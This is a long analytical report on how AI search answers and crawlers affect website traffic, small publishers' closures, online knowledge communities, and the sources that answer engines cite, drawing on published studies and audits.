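SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) found that 68% of American Google searches between January and April 2026 ended without a click, compared with 60% in 2024. SparkToro attributes the increase to AI Overviews, but the evidence is only correlational. Google changed other parts of its results page in those two years, and people's searches may have changed too.

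SparkToro's definition of a zero-click search also differs from the usual one. SparkToro counts a visit to YouTube or Google Maps as a click, although both are Google's own services. It also counts a search as zero-click if the person rewords it and tries again. Someone who searches for "repot orchid", then "repot orchid in flower", and clicks on the grower's page has made two searches, the first of which is zero-click. In the 2026 data, 39% of searches ended with no further action, 29% led to another search and 32% led to a click.

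For website owners, clicks to outside sites are the more useful measure. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* reports 232 for every 1,000 searches in 2026, down from 360 in 2024. But the 2024 figure came from a Datos panel and the 2026 figure from a Similarweb panel, and SparkToro itself calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges". Panels can produce very different figures. In June 2026, Datos found that 40% of American searches sent a click to the open web, according to Search Engine Journal. Datos described this as a record low, so the direction is probably right, but the difference between 360 and 232 is not a reliable measure of the loss.

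The Pew Research Center's figures from March 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. According to MediaPost, Google objected to the study, saying that claims about search traffic often rely on incomplete and skewed data. The difference in click rates is also only a correlation, because Google chose which searches got a summary.

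### Google's claim that total clicks are stable

According to Search Engine Journal, Liz Reid of Google has called the total volume of clicks from its ordinary results "relatively stable". If clicks had fallen from 360 to 232 per 1,000 searches, Google would need 55% more searches to keep total clicks unchanged. Google has said that AI Overviews increased use by more than 10% for the kinds of searches that show them, in markets such as the United States and India. That increase would offset only a small part of such a fall.

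In July 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that its AI features were "sending billions of clicks to websites every week", PPC Land reported. *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot check a similar statement by another Google executive. At more than 5 trillion searches a year and 232 clicks per 1,000 searches, Google would send websites about 22 billion clicks a week. Even if Pichai's statement is accurate, a few billion clicks from AI features would be consistent with either a gain or a large loss overall.

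Critics of Google often cite a court filing in which the company said that the open web was "already in rapid decline" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Google got caught saying the open web is in 'rapid decline'*). Google replied that it meant display advertising on the open web. The filing is therefore poor evidence about clicks, although a fall in advertising would also hurt many small sites.

On December 1, 2026, Google's Search Console began to show site owners some data on the clicks they get from AI features. Google says that half the sites that appear in those features every day have a higher click rate there than in search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) did not find this on most of the sites he checked, though he says they aren't a fair sample. His sites appeared in the AI features more often than before, but the click rate had fallen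 on most of them. The new reports count clicks, so they can't show how many clicks an AI answer prevented.

Google could test Reid's claim directly by publishing monthly totals of searches and of unpaid clicks to websites it does not own, starting from early 2023. It would need to separate Search from Discover, and searches with an AI answer from those without. It could also follow a fixed set of sites, grouped by their 2023 traffic, because a steady total could hide a shift from small sites to large ones. Google would still need an experiment to measure how much of any change AI caused. It could hide AI features from a random sample of users and publish the results.

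### Visits by machines

While visits from people fell, AI companies' crawlers fetched a great many pages. In July 2025 Cloudflare used its traffic records to compare the pages each company fetched with the visitors it sent back. Anthropic fetched about 38,000 pages per visitor, OpenAI about 1,100, Perplexity about 195 and Google about 5. These ratios are more than a year old and have probably changed a lot. Anthropic's was about 287,000 in January 2025, before it added web search to its Claude chatbot. The ratios also omit visitors from apps that don't send the website a record of where the click came from, so the true values were lower.

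Over the year to July 2025, Cloudflare attributed about 80% of AI crawling to training, 18% to search and 2% to requests made on behalf of a user. A high ratio of fetches to clicks therefore does not mean that 38,000 people read an answer and only one clicked.

A training crawler copies a page's text for use in building a model. The model may then answer questions on the subject for years without leaving any trace in the website's logs. A search crawler keeps an index up to date. An answer engine or agent makes a live fetch when it needs a page to answer a particular person's question. OpenAI uses the name GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for its index and ChatGPT-User for live fetches, so a site owner can count them separately if the crawlers identify themselves accurately.

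Live fetches are the closest measure of lost visits in the logs, but they aren't an exact count. They can overstate the loss because an agent might open ten pages where a person would have opened two, and they can understate it because agents also answer from stored copies. To learn whether agents were replacing readers, a site owner would need to compare live fetches with readers' visits to the same pages and leave out training crawls.

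Machine visits can also cost more to serve than human ones. People mostly read popular pages, which a large website can store temporarily near its readers. Crawlers read everything, including old pages that the main servers have to retrieve. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bots made up about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. The bandwidth it used for images and other media had risen by 50% since January 2024.

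Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, reported that a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth, or roughly 7 cents per gigabyte. If ten crawlers copied every page of a simple site each week, and the site had 500 pages of 2 megabytes each, they would download about 43 gigabytes a month, which would cost about $3 at that price. Crawlers put more strain on forums, wikis and shops because their software builds pages on request. A crawler that follows every combination of filters and dates can request far more pages than the site has articles, and slow the site down for everyone else.

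Bots can also distort traffic records. In 2025 Wikimedia noticed an unusual rise in apparently human visits, many of them from Brazil, and found that much of it came from bots built to look like people. After it corrected its counts, human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. The owner of a small site, without Wikimedia's engineers, could mistake the same bots for new readers.

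## Whether small sites close or stop publishing

Traffic records show how many visits a site lost, but not whether its owner carried on with fewer readers, published less, stopped publishing, or closed the site. News reports often don't distinguish these outcomes, but they affect agents differently. Agents still find fresh pages if the owner carries on. If the owner stops publishing, the pages they find slowly go out of date, and if the site closes, its pages disappear from the live web and eventually from search indexes.

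Sites whose owners blamed Google for their decline have had different outcomes. In Dangerous Business' *How Google and AI are Killing Travel Blogs Like Mine*, a travel blogger who was still running her site wrote that it had gone from a successful business to a "ticking time bomb" in less than a year. Geekflare, a technology site that once had 33 full-time employees and 20 freelancers, shut down its content team, according to PPC Land. GGRecon, a British gaming site, closed in October 2024.

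In October 2026 Static Media, a large publisher that also owns the car site Jalopnik, bought its rival Carscoops. Hardigree (2026), in *One Of The Last Independent Car Sites Loses Its Independence*, blames Google for the pressure on such sites. A sale is harder to classify than a closure, because Carscoops' pages are still online, but an agent that checks a fact on both sites is now using two sources with the same owner.

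### The Planet D

Dave Bouskill and Debra Corbeil, a Canadian couple, started the travel blog The Planet D in 2008. According to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), the blog "shut down" after Google introduced AI Overviews and its traffic dropped by 90%.

*Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling 'betrayed'* (2025), a longer Bloomberg account published in The Star, reports a different outcome. Traffic fell by half in the first few months after the launch, and the couple later laid off staff. When traffic was down by 90%, and revenue by almost as much, they decided to stop updating the blog and make YouTube videos instead. Agents can still read a blog that is no longer updated.

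The Planet D may have stopped updating only temporarily. By November 2025 the blog listed a guide with 2026 in its title, *Is Egypt Safe To Travel?*, and it was still online in August 2026. The guide has no publication date and may be a revision of an older post. In it, Bouskill gives advice on taxi fares, scams and emergency numbers. An agent could easily take this advice as current because of the title, and would have no way to tell when he last checked it.

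The loss looks too large for AI Overviews alone to explain, though the couple blame them and the timing fits. Google had at one point supplied 90% of the blog's visits. If that was still true in 2024, and visits from elsewhere held steady, a 90% fall means Google was sending almost nobody. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews reduced clicks by about 40% on the searches that had them. A cut of that size to the blog's Google visits would have reduced its total traffic by 36% (0.9 × 0.4), which is less than it lost in the first few months.

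Google was also changing its rankings and adding other AI features for travel. At Bloomberg's request, Similarweb analysed 67 small publishers' sites in fashion, travel, home improvement and cooking. Traffic fell in all four subjects, most in travel. Similarweb said only that overviews might have been a factor. Google objected that the sample did not represent search traffic as a whole.

### The sites Google invited to its offices

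On October 29, 2024, Google brought 20 independent publishers to its headquarters to discuss their lost traffic. At least three of them had shut down their sites by April 2025, according to The Star. Google had picked the 20 from more than 13,000 submissions that followed its September 2023 "helpful content" update, PPC Land reported. Because all 20 had lost traffic, the three closures can't be used to estimate the closure rate among small sites in general. If 5% of websites close in an ordinary year, about one of 20 would close in twelve months. The closures do suggest that severe traffic losses can lead a site to shut down.

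The entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot announced its closure less than a week after the meeting. Its traffic had fallen from 20 million views a month to a few thousand, according to Hello Partner's *News Outlet Giant Freakin’ Robot Shuts Down Amidst Google Troubles* (2024), and most of its income came from advertising. Its owner, Joshua Tyler, mainly blamed search rankings, complaining in a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2024) that one big company's sites had taken the top places for nearly every entertainment search.

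Tyler kept the YouTube channel, and Rotten Tomatoes lists reviews by him for Giant Freakin Robot from August 2025 to February 2026. The reviews may be videos. If so, he is still publishing, but a search agent that reads only text would miss his work.

GGRecon's editor-in-chief, Lloyd Coombes, announced on October 4, 2024 that the site was closing. "After 13 months battling against Google, we've run out of runway," he wrote, in a post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable. That period began in September 2023, eight months before AI Overviews launched. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google invited GGRecon's staff only after the site had shut, so GGRecon may not be one of Bloomberg's three.

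Other guests had also lost traffic before AI Overviews existed. TechRaptor, a gaming site, lost 65% of its visibility in Google's results after an update in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. By the time of the meeting it was down at least 80%, had cut four full-time staff and had spent about $55,000 on three outside audits. Mike Hardaker of Mountain Weekly News, which reviews outdoor gear, lost 91% of his traffic after the September 2023 update. He told Google that Bing still ranked his pages first or second for searches where Google ranked them much lower. That suggests Google's rankings caused much of the loss, since people moving to chatbots would not have lowered his pages in Google's results.

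Google traffic to Charleston Crafted, a home-improvement site run by Morgan McBride, fell by more than 70% around April 2024. McBride suspected that AI answers were the cause. Google was already testing them, so they could have taken some of her visits, but AI Overviews did not launch generally until May. The large ranking update that began in March is a more likely cause of such a sudden drop.

AI may have contributed to the ranking losses indirectly. Google was trying to remove machine-written spam from its results, and the search consultant Lily Ray told Bloomberg that such spam can resemble a small independent site. A crackdown could therefore hurt honest sites even if no reader saw an AI answer. Google also told its guests that traffic would not return to its September 2023 level because "the whole format of search results has changed", which could refer to AI Overviews, Reddit's higher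 rankings, or both.

Some sites stayed open after severe losses of traffic. HouseFresh, which reviews air purifiers, went from about 4,000 visitors a day to 200, but by 2026 it was more visible in Google's results than before the update. That may not bring back all the visits, because its managing editor, Gisele Navarro, had found that more people were seeing its content in overviews and fewer were clicking. On the first anniversary of the meeting, she wrote that some guests had recovered their traffic while others "saw their websites die," PPC Land (2025) reported. Retro Dodo, a site about old video games, said it was close to going out of business after losing 85% of its search traffic and revenue, but it was still online in July 2026. Whether an owner closes a site probably depends on savings and other income as well as traffic, because the site has to stay open long enough to benefit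 from a recovery.

### Accounts from 2026

Two owners who described their losses in 2026 had cut back but not closed. The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026) kept its full team for months while losing money, then had to lay people off. Its owner blames Google's updates and says AI Overviews and changes to Google's Discover feed have made clicks harder to get.

All About Berlin, a guide to settling in the city, is stronger evidence of an effect from AI. Nicolas Bouliane has run the site since 2017 and lived off it since 2020. *AI is killing All About Berlin* (Bouliane, 2026) reports that its traffic grew for seven years, then fell by 75% after AI Overviews arrived. It shows a Google search where his page is still the first ordinary result, below advertisements and an AI answer, so a lower ranking can't explain the loss on that search. But this is only one search, and some of his readers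 may have switched to chatbots.

Bouliane has not closed the site, but he is preparing to earn a living another way instead of writing new guides. Other owners have told him privately that they have put their work behind a paywall, or keep their sites online but no longer update them. Economically, this is to be expected when hosting a site costs much less than writing for it.

Government offices send people to All About Berlin, and the city's immigration office uses its data. If Bouliane stopped updating the site, an agent could keep giving people outdated fees and waiting times.

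### What publishers expect

Surveys of publishers mostly cover what they expect to happen. In the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), media leaders expected traffic from search engines to fall by 43% over three years. The institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveyed 280 people in 51 countries and territories in November and December 2025, and 268 of them answered this question. About a fifth expected to lose more than 75% of their search traffic, and a few expected to lose less than 20%.

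The institute invited people who held senior positions at publishing companies, which leaves out most people who run a small site alone. Of the 280, 179 were editors-in-chief, chief executives, managing directors or heads of digital. About half worked for organisations that began in print, a fifth for broadcasters, and just over a fifth for publishers that started online. Most were from Europe or the United States. The institute says the group is not a representative sample.

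The people surveyed may have underestimated the fall. Their forecast of 43% over three years is about 17% a year, but the same report includes a 33% fall in Google search traffic that Chartbeat had just measured over a single year. Chartbeat's clients and the people surveyed are different groups, so this comparison can't settle how accurate the forecast is.

Publishers that expect to lose traffic do not necessarily expect to close. In the same survey, 53% of respondents were confident about their own company's prospects. Subscriptions or loyal readers can keep a publisher going, as can a change in what it publishes. The share of respondents who planned to produce more original investigations and on-the-ground reporting was 91 percentage points larger than the share who planned to produce less. For "service journalism", meaning practical advice, the share who planned to produce less was 42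 points larger. If they follow through, agents would find more original reporting on news sites but fewer practical guides, such as how to file a tax return, even if no publisher closed.

### Fewer questions, but not fewer edits

The clearest measured fall in publishing is at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Burtch, Lee and Chen studied the site from October 2021 to March 2023 in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024). Visits and new questions fell after the release of ChatGPT, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well. Reddit's programming communities showed no such fall. Burtch and colleagues suggest that social ties kept people on Reddit, since newer users accounted for most of the decline at Stack Overflow.

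*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months. In their data, posting fell among users of all levels of experience. This is more worrying than a fall among beginners alone, because experienced users write many of the good answers.

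Both studies cover a period when ChatGPT answered from its training data, so they show how a chatbot can affect a forum without searching the web. The decline has since gone much further. By the end of 2025, people were asking a few thousand questions a month, down from around 200,000 at the site's peak. AI explains only part of the decline, because the number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT.

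The fall in the number of questions also overstates the loss to agents, because the web loses very little when ChatGPT answers a beginner's question that Stack Overflow has already answered fifty times. The loss is greater when a programmer finds a fault in newly released software and solves it privately with a chatbot, leaving no page where other agents can find the solution. The usual test of whether a site has closed misses this loss, since Stack Overflow's old answers remain online.

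Wikipedia has held up better. The King's College London researchers who found no fall in its use after ChatGPT's launch also found no fall in the number of edits or editors in twelve languages. But *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that, among new and popular articles, editing and reading fell more for those whose content ChatGPT could closely reproduce. Both findings can be true if editors have moved to other subjects, or if the affected articles are too few to change the total. Both studies mainly concern chatbots, so they don't show whether Wikipedia will eventually lose editors because AI Overviews have reduced its visits.

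### How often pages vanished before AI search

Web pages were disappearing long before AI search. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) checked a sample of nearly a million pages in October 2023, before the launch of AI Overviews. Of the pages that had existed in 2013, 38% were gone. A constant rate of loss would have to be about 4.7% a year to produce that result:

1 − 0.62^(1/10) = 0.047

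Of the pages sampled from 2013 to 2023, 25% were gone, including 16% whose sites still worked and 9% whose entire sites had disappeared. A missing page is therefore usually a sign that the owner tidied up or reorganised the site rather than closed it.

Domain registrations are a worse measure of closures. Even before AI search, roughly a quarter of .com and .net names lapsed at renewal, and many of those had never been used for a real website. Owners can also keep renewing the names of abandoned blogs for years, and a spammer can register a thousand new names in a day, so total registrations could rise while the number of people writing for small sites fell.

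Small publishers' dependence on large platforms also made them vulnerable before AI search. The discussion site MetaFilter (2014) had to cut its staff of eight after losing Google traffic and advertising income. Columbia Journalism Review describes the closures of Rare and Little Things, which had relied on Facebook for readers. The cryptocurrency news site CCN blamed a Google ranking update when it announced that it was closing, according to The Block's *CCN is closing and says Google is to blame*.

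This history makes the larger claims about closures hard to interpret. In the post announcing his own closure, which Bjarnason quotes, Tyler wrote that "hundreds" of independent publishers had shut in two years. If the 13,000 submissions to Google represented 13,000 sites, and 5% of sites close in an ordinary year, about 1,270 of them would have closed in two years anyway. Hundreds of closures could therefore be a serious new problem or no change, depending on how many sites Tyler had in mind.

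### Measuring closures

The case reports show that some owners closed their sites or stopped writing after losing visits, and a few of them give good reasons to blame AI. The reports can't show how many owners would have stopped anyway, and none of this evidence measures an increase in closures caused by AI search.

A study of whether small sites close or stop publishing would start with a list of those that were publishing regularly in 2023, taken from a web archive so that it included sites that later closed. Researchers would record each month whether each site still loaded and whether it had published anything new. They would need to compare pages with earlier copies, because an owner can make an old guide look new by putting "2026" in its title. A site with no new or substantially revised pages for a year would count as inactive, and one that no longer loaded would count as closed. Sites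 that had been sold would be a separate category.

The researchers could use the staggered launch of AI Overviews for comparison, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did for Wikipedia. English-language sites with mainly American readers faced overviews from May 2024, and German sites with mainly German readers from 2025. If overviews caused closures, the closure rate should have risen first among the American sites, and most among those that relied on informational searches. Ranking updates that affected both countries at once would not produce that pattern.

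The gap between the launches is short, though. GGRecon held out for 13 months, and if most owners last that long, German sites would have had overviews by the time many American sites closed. The researchers would therefore also want each owner's Search Console records, to rule out a fall in ranking. Some owners of closed sites will no longer have these records, and others won't reply.

If 5% of sites normally close in a year and AI search raised that to 7%, the study would need about 2,200 sites in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also need to count new sites, because agents could still have as many independent sources as before if new ones published original pages on the same subjects.

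## Audits of the sites that answer engines cite

Agents could end up with fewer sources even if no small site closed, because an answer engine might cite only a few existing sites. Researchers check for this with audits, in which they send the same queries to several systems, save the addresses each one cites, and compare them with the ordinary search results for those queries. An audit shows which pages a system cites but not which ones people visit, because no searchers take part.

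The largest audit found that AI answers favour popular sites, while several others found that they cite more of the less popular ones. The audits disagree partly because the researchers counted different things.

### How audits compare two lists

An audit can count page addresses or whole sites. If Google lists one page from the orchid grower's site and an answer engine cites another, the two lists share a site but no page address.

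The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If an answer cites three pages and all three are among Google's ten results, the similarity is 3/10, or 0.3. That is the maximum for a list of three and a list of ten, so a low value may just mean that one list is short.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of health questions, compared the sources of Google's AI Overviews with the top five ordinary results and found 6,412 in common. Depending on the measure, the overlap can be reported as 44% (the share of ordinary results), 27% (the share of the overviews' sources) or 0.20 (the Jaccard similarity).

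Two lists can also differ by chance. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent each of 100 queries to Google twice at the same moment. The average similarity between the two sets was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overview sources and 0.46 for Gemini, Google's chatbot. An audit that runs each query once will therefore find some difference between two systems even if they work in the same way.

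### The largest audit

Aral and colleagues ran about 12,000 queries in 2024 and repeated them in 2025. They covered seven countries in the first year and 243 in the second, collecting 2.8 million sets of results. They studied only Google, comparing its AI Overviews with the ordinary results on the first page.

The 2.8 million results come from 11,372 distinct English-language queries, which the researchers repeated from different countries. This is a good way to study where Google shows overviews, but a weaker way to measure which sites overviews cite in general, because an unusual query counts up to 250 times.

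Aral and colleagues measured popularity with a list of the million most popular domains from Cisco, a network equipment company. Cisco ranks domains by how often devices on its network look them up, which isn't quite the same as how often people visit them. For each results page with an overview, the researchers calculated what share of the links went to the top 1,000 domains, to the rest of the million, and to domains not on the list. On average, overviews linked more to the top 1,000 and less to the long tail than ordinary results did.

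A figure in the paper's supplement seems to conflict with its main result. Of the domains in AI Overviews, 23.3% were missing from Cisco's list, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results. Both findings can be right, because averaging the shares for each page can give a different answer from pooling all the links. Suppose one overview cites only Wikipedia, and another cites nine sites, three of them in the top 1,000. The average share for the top 1,000 is 67% (the mean of 100% and 33%), but only four of the ten links, or 40%, go to those sites. Many short overviews citing one or two famous sites could therefore produce the main result, even if overviews as a whole cite plenty of little-known sites. The two figures may also cover different sets of pages, since the average leaves out pages without an overview.

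### Measuring variety within an answer

Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers contain less varied information. They split each overview into sentences or bullet points, and each ordinary results page into its snippets. A language model turned every piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much as some search tools do when they match pages to queries. The researchers then compared every piece with every other piece from the same overview or page:

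variety = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as vectors, and it is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Variety is the average of 1 minus each similarity. If an overview has three sentences with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its variety is the average of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.3. Three snippets with pairwise similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would have a variety of 0.6.

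Overviews scored lower than ordinary results in every subject, and the gap doesn't seem to be an artefact of style. Style could have affected the scores because a single system writes the whole overview, while snippets come from many authors. However, the gap grew when the researchers had another model reword a quarter of the sample, including both overviews and snippets. It also remained when they used a newer model to produce the scores.

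The measure supports the claim that someone who reads only the overview sees a narrower range of material, but it can't show that the overview drew on fewer sites. Five sentences on repotting an orchid could come from five different growers and still be close in meaning because they all answer the same question. A list of snippets scores as more varied if two of them are off topic.

### Credibility

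The audits also disagree about credibility. Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news and media sites, and counted medium ratings as low. They found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. Only about a fifth of the domains had a rating, and a grower's site would almost certainly have none.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers sent 55,393 trending searches, half of them about sport, to Google from the United States in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the overviews' sources averaged 0.73 and the other links on the same pages averaged 0.61. The overviews' sources scored higher in all 19 subject categories. This scale covered more of the links, 60% of the overviews' and 49% of the others. But the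 researchers collected every link on the first page, about 32 per search, so their comparison probably includes many social media and video links that a list of ten results would leave out.

AI answers don't seem to cite consistently better or worse sites than ordinary search results. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews had questionable ratings, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results. In the health audit, overviews cited commercial health publishers more often than ordinary results did, and university hospitals and government health services less often. An agent that relies on overviews for health questions may therefore miss some of the most authoritative pages.

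### Fewer sources per answer

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode with ordinary Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries. Most of the queries were trending topics from the summer of 2025 and related questions.

AI answers cited an average of 4.3 addresses on 3.4 sites, while an ordinary results page had an average of 10.3 addresses on 7.3 sites. Citations varied widely between systems, with Grok citing nothing in 82% of its answers and Gemini citing nothing in 38%.

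These citation patterns can change quickly. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Grok gave an average of 52 citations per question, and always at least one. The questions were different, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large an increase. Not all AI answers cite only a few sources, either. In the data from Grossman and colleagues, AI Overviews cited an average of 9.2 sources, slightly more than the 8.8 ordinary results on the page.

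### Whether the same few sites get the citations

An engine that cites four pages per answer might cite the same four sites every time or different ones for each question. Zhang and colleagues used the Gini index to measure this, and all six AI engines had a lower (more equal) index than Google or Bing.

Statistical tests support this only weakly. Gemini and Grok, which gave the fewest citations, were the only answer engines that differed from both ordinary search engines. ChatGPT differed only from Google, and AI Mode, Copilot and Perplexity did not differ clearly from either.

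Counting fewer citations can lower the Gini index even if the engine's behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose an engine always gives half its citations to Wikipedia and spreads the rest evenly over 100 small sites. After 2,000 citations, Wikipedia has 1,000 and each small site has 10, so the index is 0.49. After only 20 citations, Wikipedia has 10 and ten small sites have one each. The other 90 sites haven't been cited yet, so they are left out of the calculation and the index is 0.41.

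The share of citations that go to the top sites is less sensitive to this problem. Xu and colleagues report it for AI Overviews and for all the links on the same results pages:

| Most frequent sites | Share of AI Overview citations | Share of first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 20.0% | 47.0% |
| Top 10 | 29.7% | 54.5% |
| Top 50 | 48.3% | 67.6% |
| Top 100 | 57.1% | 72.3% |

Overviews were clearly less concentrated here, though counting 32 links per page probably exaggerates the gap. If every results page has a row of videos, YouTube will have a large share of the links however the ordinary results are ranked.

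Even so, more than half of the overviews' citations went to 100 sites. Other audits of AI systems also found a few heavily cited sites and many rarely cited ones. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which covers models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, the 200 most-cited sites received about a third of all citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that the top 25 sites received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Copilot's. Although Perplexity's top 25 sites had a slightly larger share than ChatGPT's, its Gini index was lower (0.56 against 0.65), perhaps because it cited 88% of its sites only once or twice.

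Liu and colleagues found that concentration varied even more widely among ten Chinese and American systems. They asked each one 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations of 6,356 sites. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of the citations from DeepSeek and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu.

### Engines that cite their owners' sites

Wenxin's citations are concentrated partly because it often cites sites owned by its parent company, Baidu. Those sites received 24.4% of its citations, and the publishing platform Baijiahao alone received 20%. ByteDance's sites received 25.9% of the citations from its chatbot Doubao, and Tencent's sites received 14.2% of the citations from its chatbot Yuanbao.

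Liu and colleagues compared these shares with those the same sites received from the other systems. Wenxin cited Baidu's sites 13.7 times as often as the others did, Doubao cited ByteDance's 13.5 times as often, and Yuanbao cited Tencent's 6.3 times as often. The comparison group includes American systems, which rarely cite Chinese sites, so the ratios overstate how much each company differs from its Chinese rivals. A company may also be able to crawl its own sites more easily than its competitors can, which would raise its ratio just as deliberate favouritism would.

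Google shows a milder form of this. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google sites more often than ordinary results did, while most other large sites lost citations.

Citations concentrated on a few sites can still go to many authors. In Liu and colleagues' audit, on average about eight of each system's ten most-cited sites were ones where ordinary users could publish, such as Reddit and YouTube. A grower who posts advice on such a site may be cited more often than one with an independent website, but the platform then controls the page and most of the income from it.

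### Different engines, different pages

In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, 38% of all the sites appeared in both AI and ordinary results, 37% appeared only in AI results, and the remaining 25% appeared only in Google or Bing results. About half of the sites that the AI engines cited (37 out of every 75) were therefore missing from the first pages of ordinary results. Some of this difference is expected, because six AI engines have more chances than two search engines to return an unusual site.

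*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers with Google's top ten results for 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services, such as smartphones and airlines. The average similarity between the AI's list of sites and Google's was 15.2% for Perplexity, 12.6% for Claude, 11.1% for Gemini and 4.0% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o and Google had no sites in common for more than half of the requests.

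The engines cited slightly more of the same sites for little-known products than for famous ones. Chen and colleagues compared 108 questions about famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, with 108 about more specialised ones, such as two makes of coffee maker. Overlap with Google was 3 to 4 percentage points higher for the specialised brands with every system except GPT-4o, where it hardly changed. The number of different sites relative to citations was also lower for the specialised brands, at 69% compared with 74%. This is probably because few sites have pages about such products, so every engine has to use them. An agent that tries another engine is therefore most likely to get the same site again on the subjects where it most needs a second source.

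AI engines also cited newer pages than Google did. For consumer electronics, the median age was 62 days for Claude and 130 days for Google, and for cars it was 148 and 493 days. The exact gap is uncertain because Chen and colleagues could date only 62% of Google's electronics pages and 44% of its car pages. But if AI engines do tend to cite newer pages, a site that is no longer updated may disappear from AI answers sooner than from Google's ordinary results.

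*Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the most extreme figures, from a comparison of ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on June 6, 2026. Of the 528 addresses the four engines cited, 96.4% appeared in only one engine, as did 89% of the sites. No two engines shared an address among their first five citations for any of the ten prompts that all four answered.

These percentages come from just 15 prompts, all about software for tracking how often AI systems mention a company. Tannenbaum's company sells such software, and many similar marketing pages cover the subject. Engines would probably agree more on a question with one official source, such as the fee for a residence permit.

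Tannenbaum argues that short citation lists can't explain the low overlap. If each engine had drawn its citations at random from all the addresses that the four cited for a prompt, the average similarity would have been 0.127, but it was 0.007. This rules out short lists as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the engines favor particular kinds of sources. If thousands of pages are suitable, engines with no such preference could still almost never pick the same one.

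Ordinary search engines differ a lot too. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing using rank-biased overlap, a measure of similarity from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of each list. The overlap between the two engines was 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews. Switching from one company's index to another's may therefore change the sources more than adding AI does.

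Overlap also looks much higher when researchers pool the questions. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) listed the 100 sites that each system cited most over 11,000 queries. The lists for AI Overviews and ordinary Google results were 68% similar, whereas Grossman and colleagues found 18% when they compared addresses question by question. The two systems mostly rely on the same well-known sites but choose different pages from them for a given question. The list for GPT-4o mini with web search was only 25% similar to Google's, so that model favoured different sites. It cited news agencies and encyclopedias more and almost never cited social media.

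### Reconciling the audits

Most of these findings can be true at once. Suppose Google lists ten sites for each of 100 questions about plants. Six are the same big sites every time, and four are specialist sites that differ for each question, so specialists fill 400 of the 1,000 places, or 40%. An answer engine then cites three sites per question, one of the big ones and two of the specialists. Its answers have fewer sources, but its citations are less concentrated, because specialists now fill 200 of the 300 places, or 67%. The other 200 specialists that Google listed do not appear in the answers.

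A second answer engine might cite the other two specialists each time. Each engine would look equally narrow to its users, but between them they would cite all 400. So a small number of sources per answer doesn't prove that the whole system draws on fewer sites. The visits from ChatGPT that Shi and colleagues studied had a similar pattern.

A site that Google leaves out of its top ten isn't necessarily small. Zhang and colleagues looked up the cited sites in Tranco, a public ranking of a million sites by popularity. Half of the ranked sites that Copilot cited were in the top 3,912, and half of Google's were in the top 746. ChatGPT's median was 713, almost the same as Google's. Even a site at rank 3,912 is far more popular than the orchid grower's. The ranking covered only about half of the cited sites, so these medians leave out most of the very small ones.

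Grossman and colleagues have better evidence on small sites. They found that AI Overviews cited more distinct sites than ordinary Google results did, but only among sites ranked lower than 100,000th. Gemini did so among sites ranked lower than 10,000th. So AI answers reached some little-known sites that the ordinary results missed.

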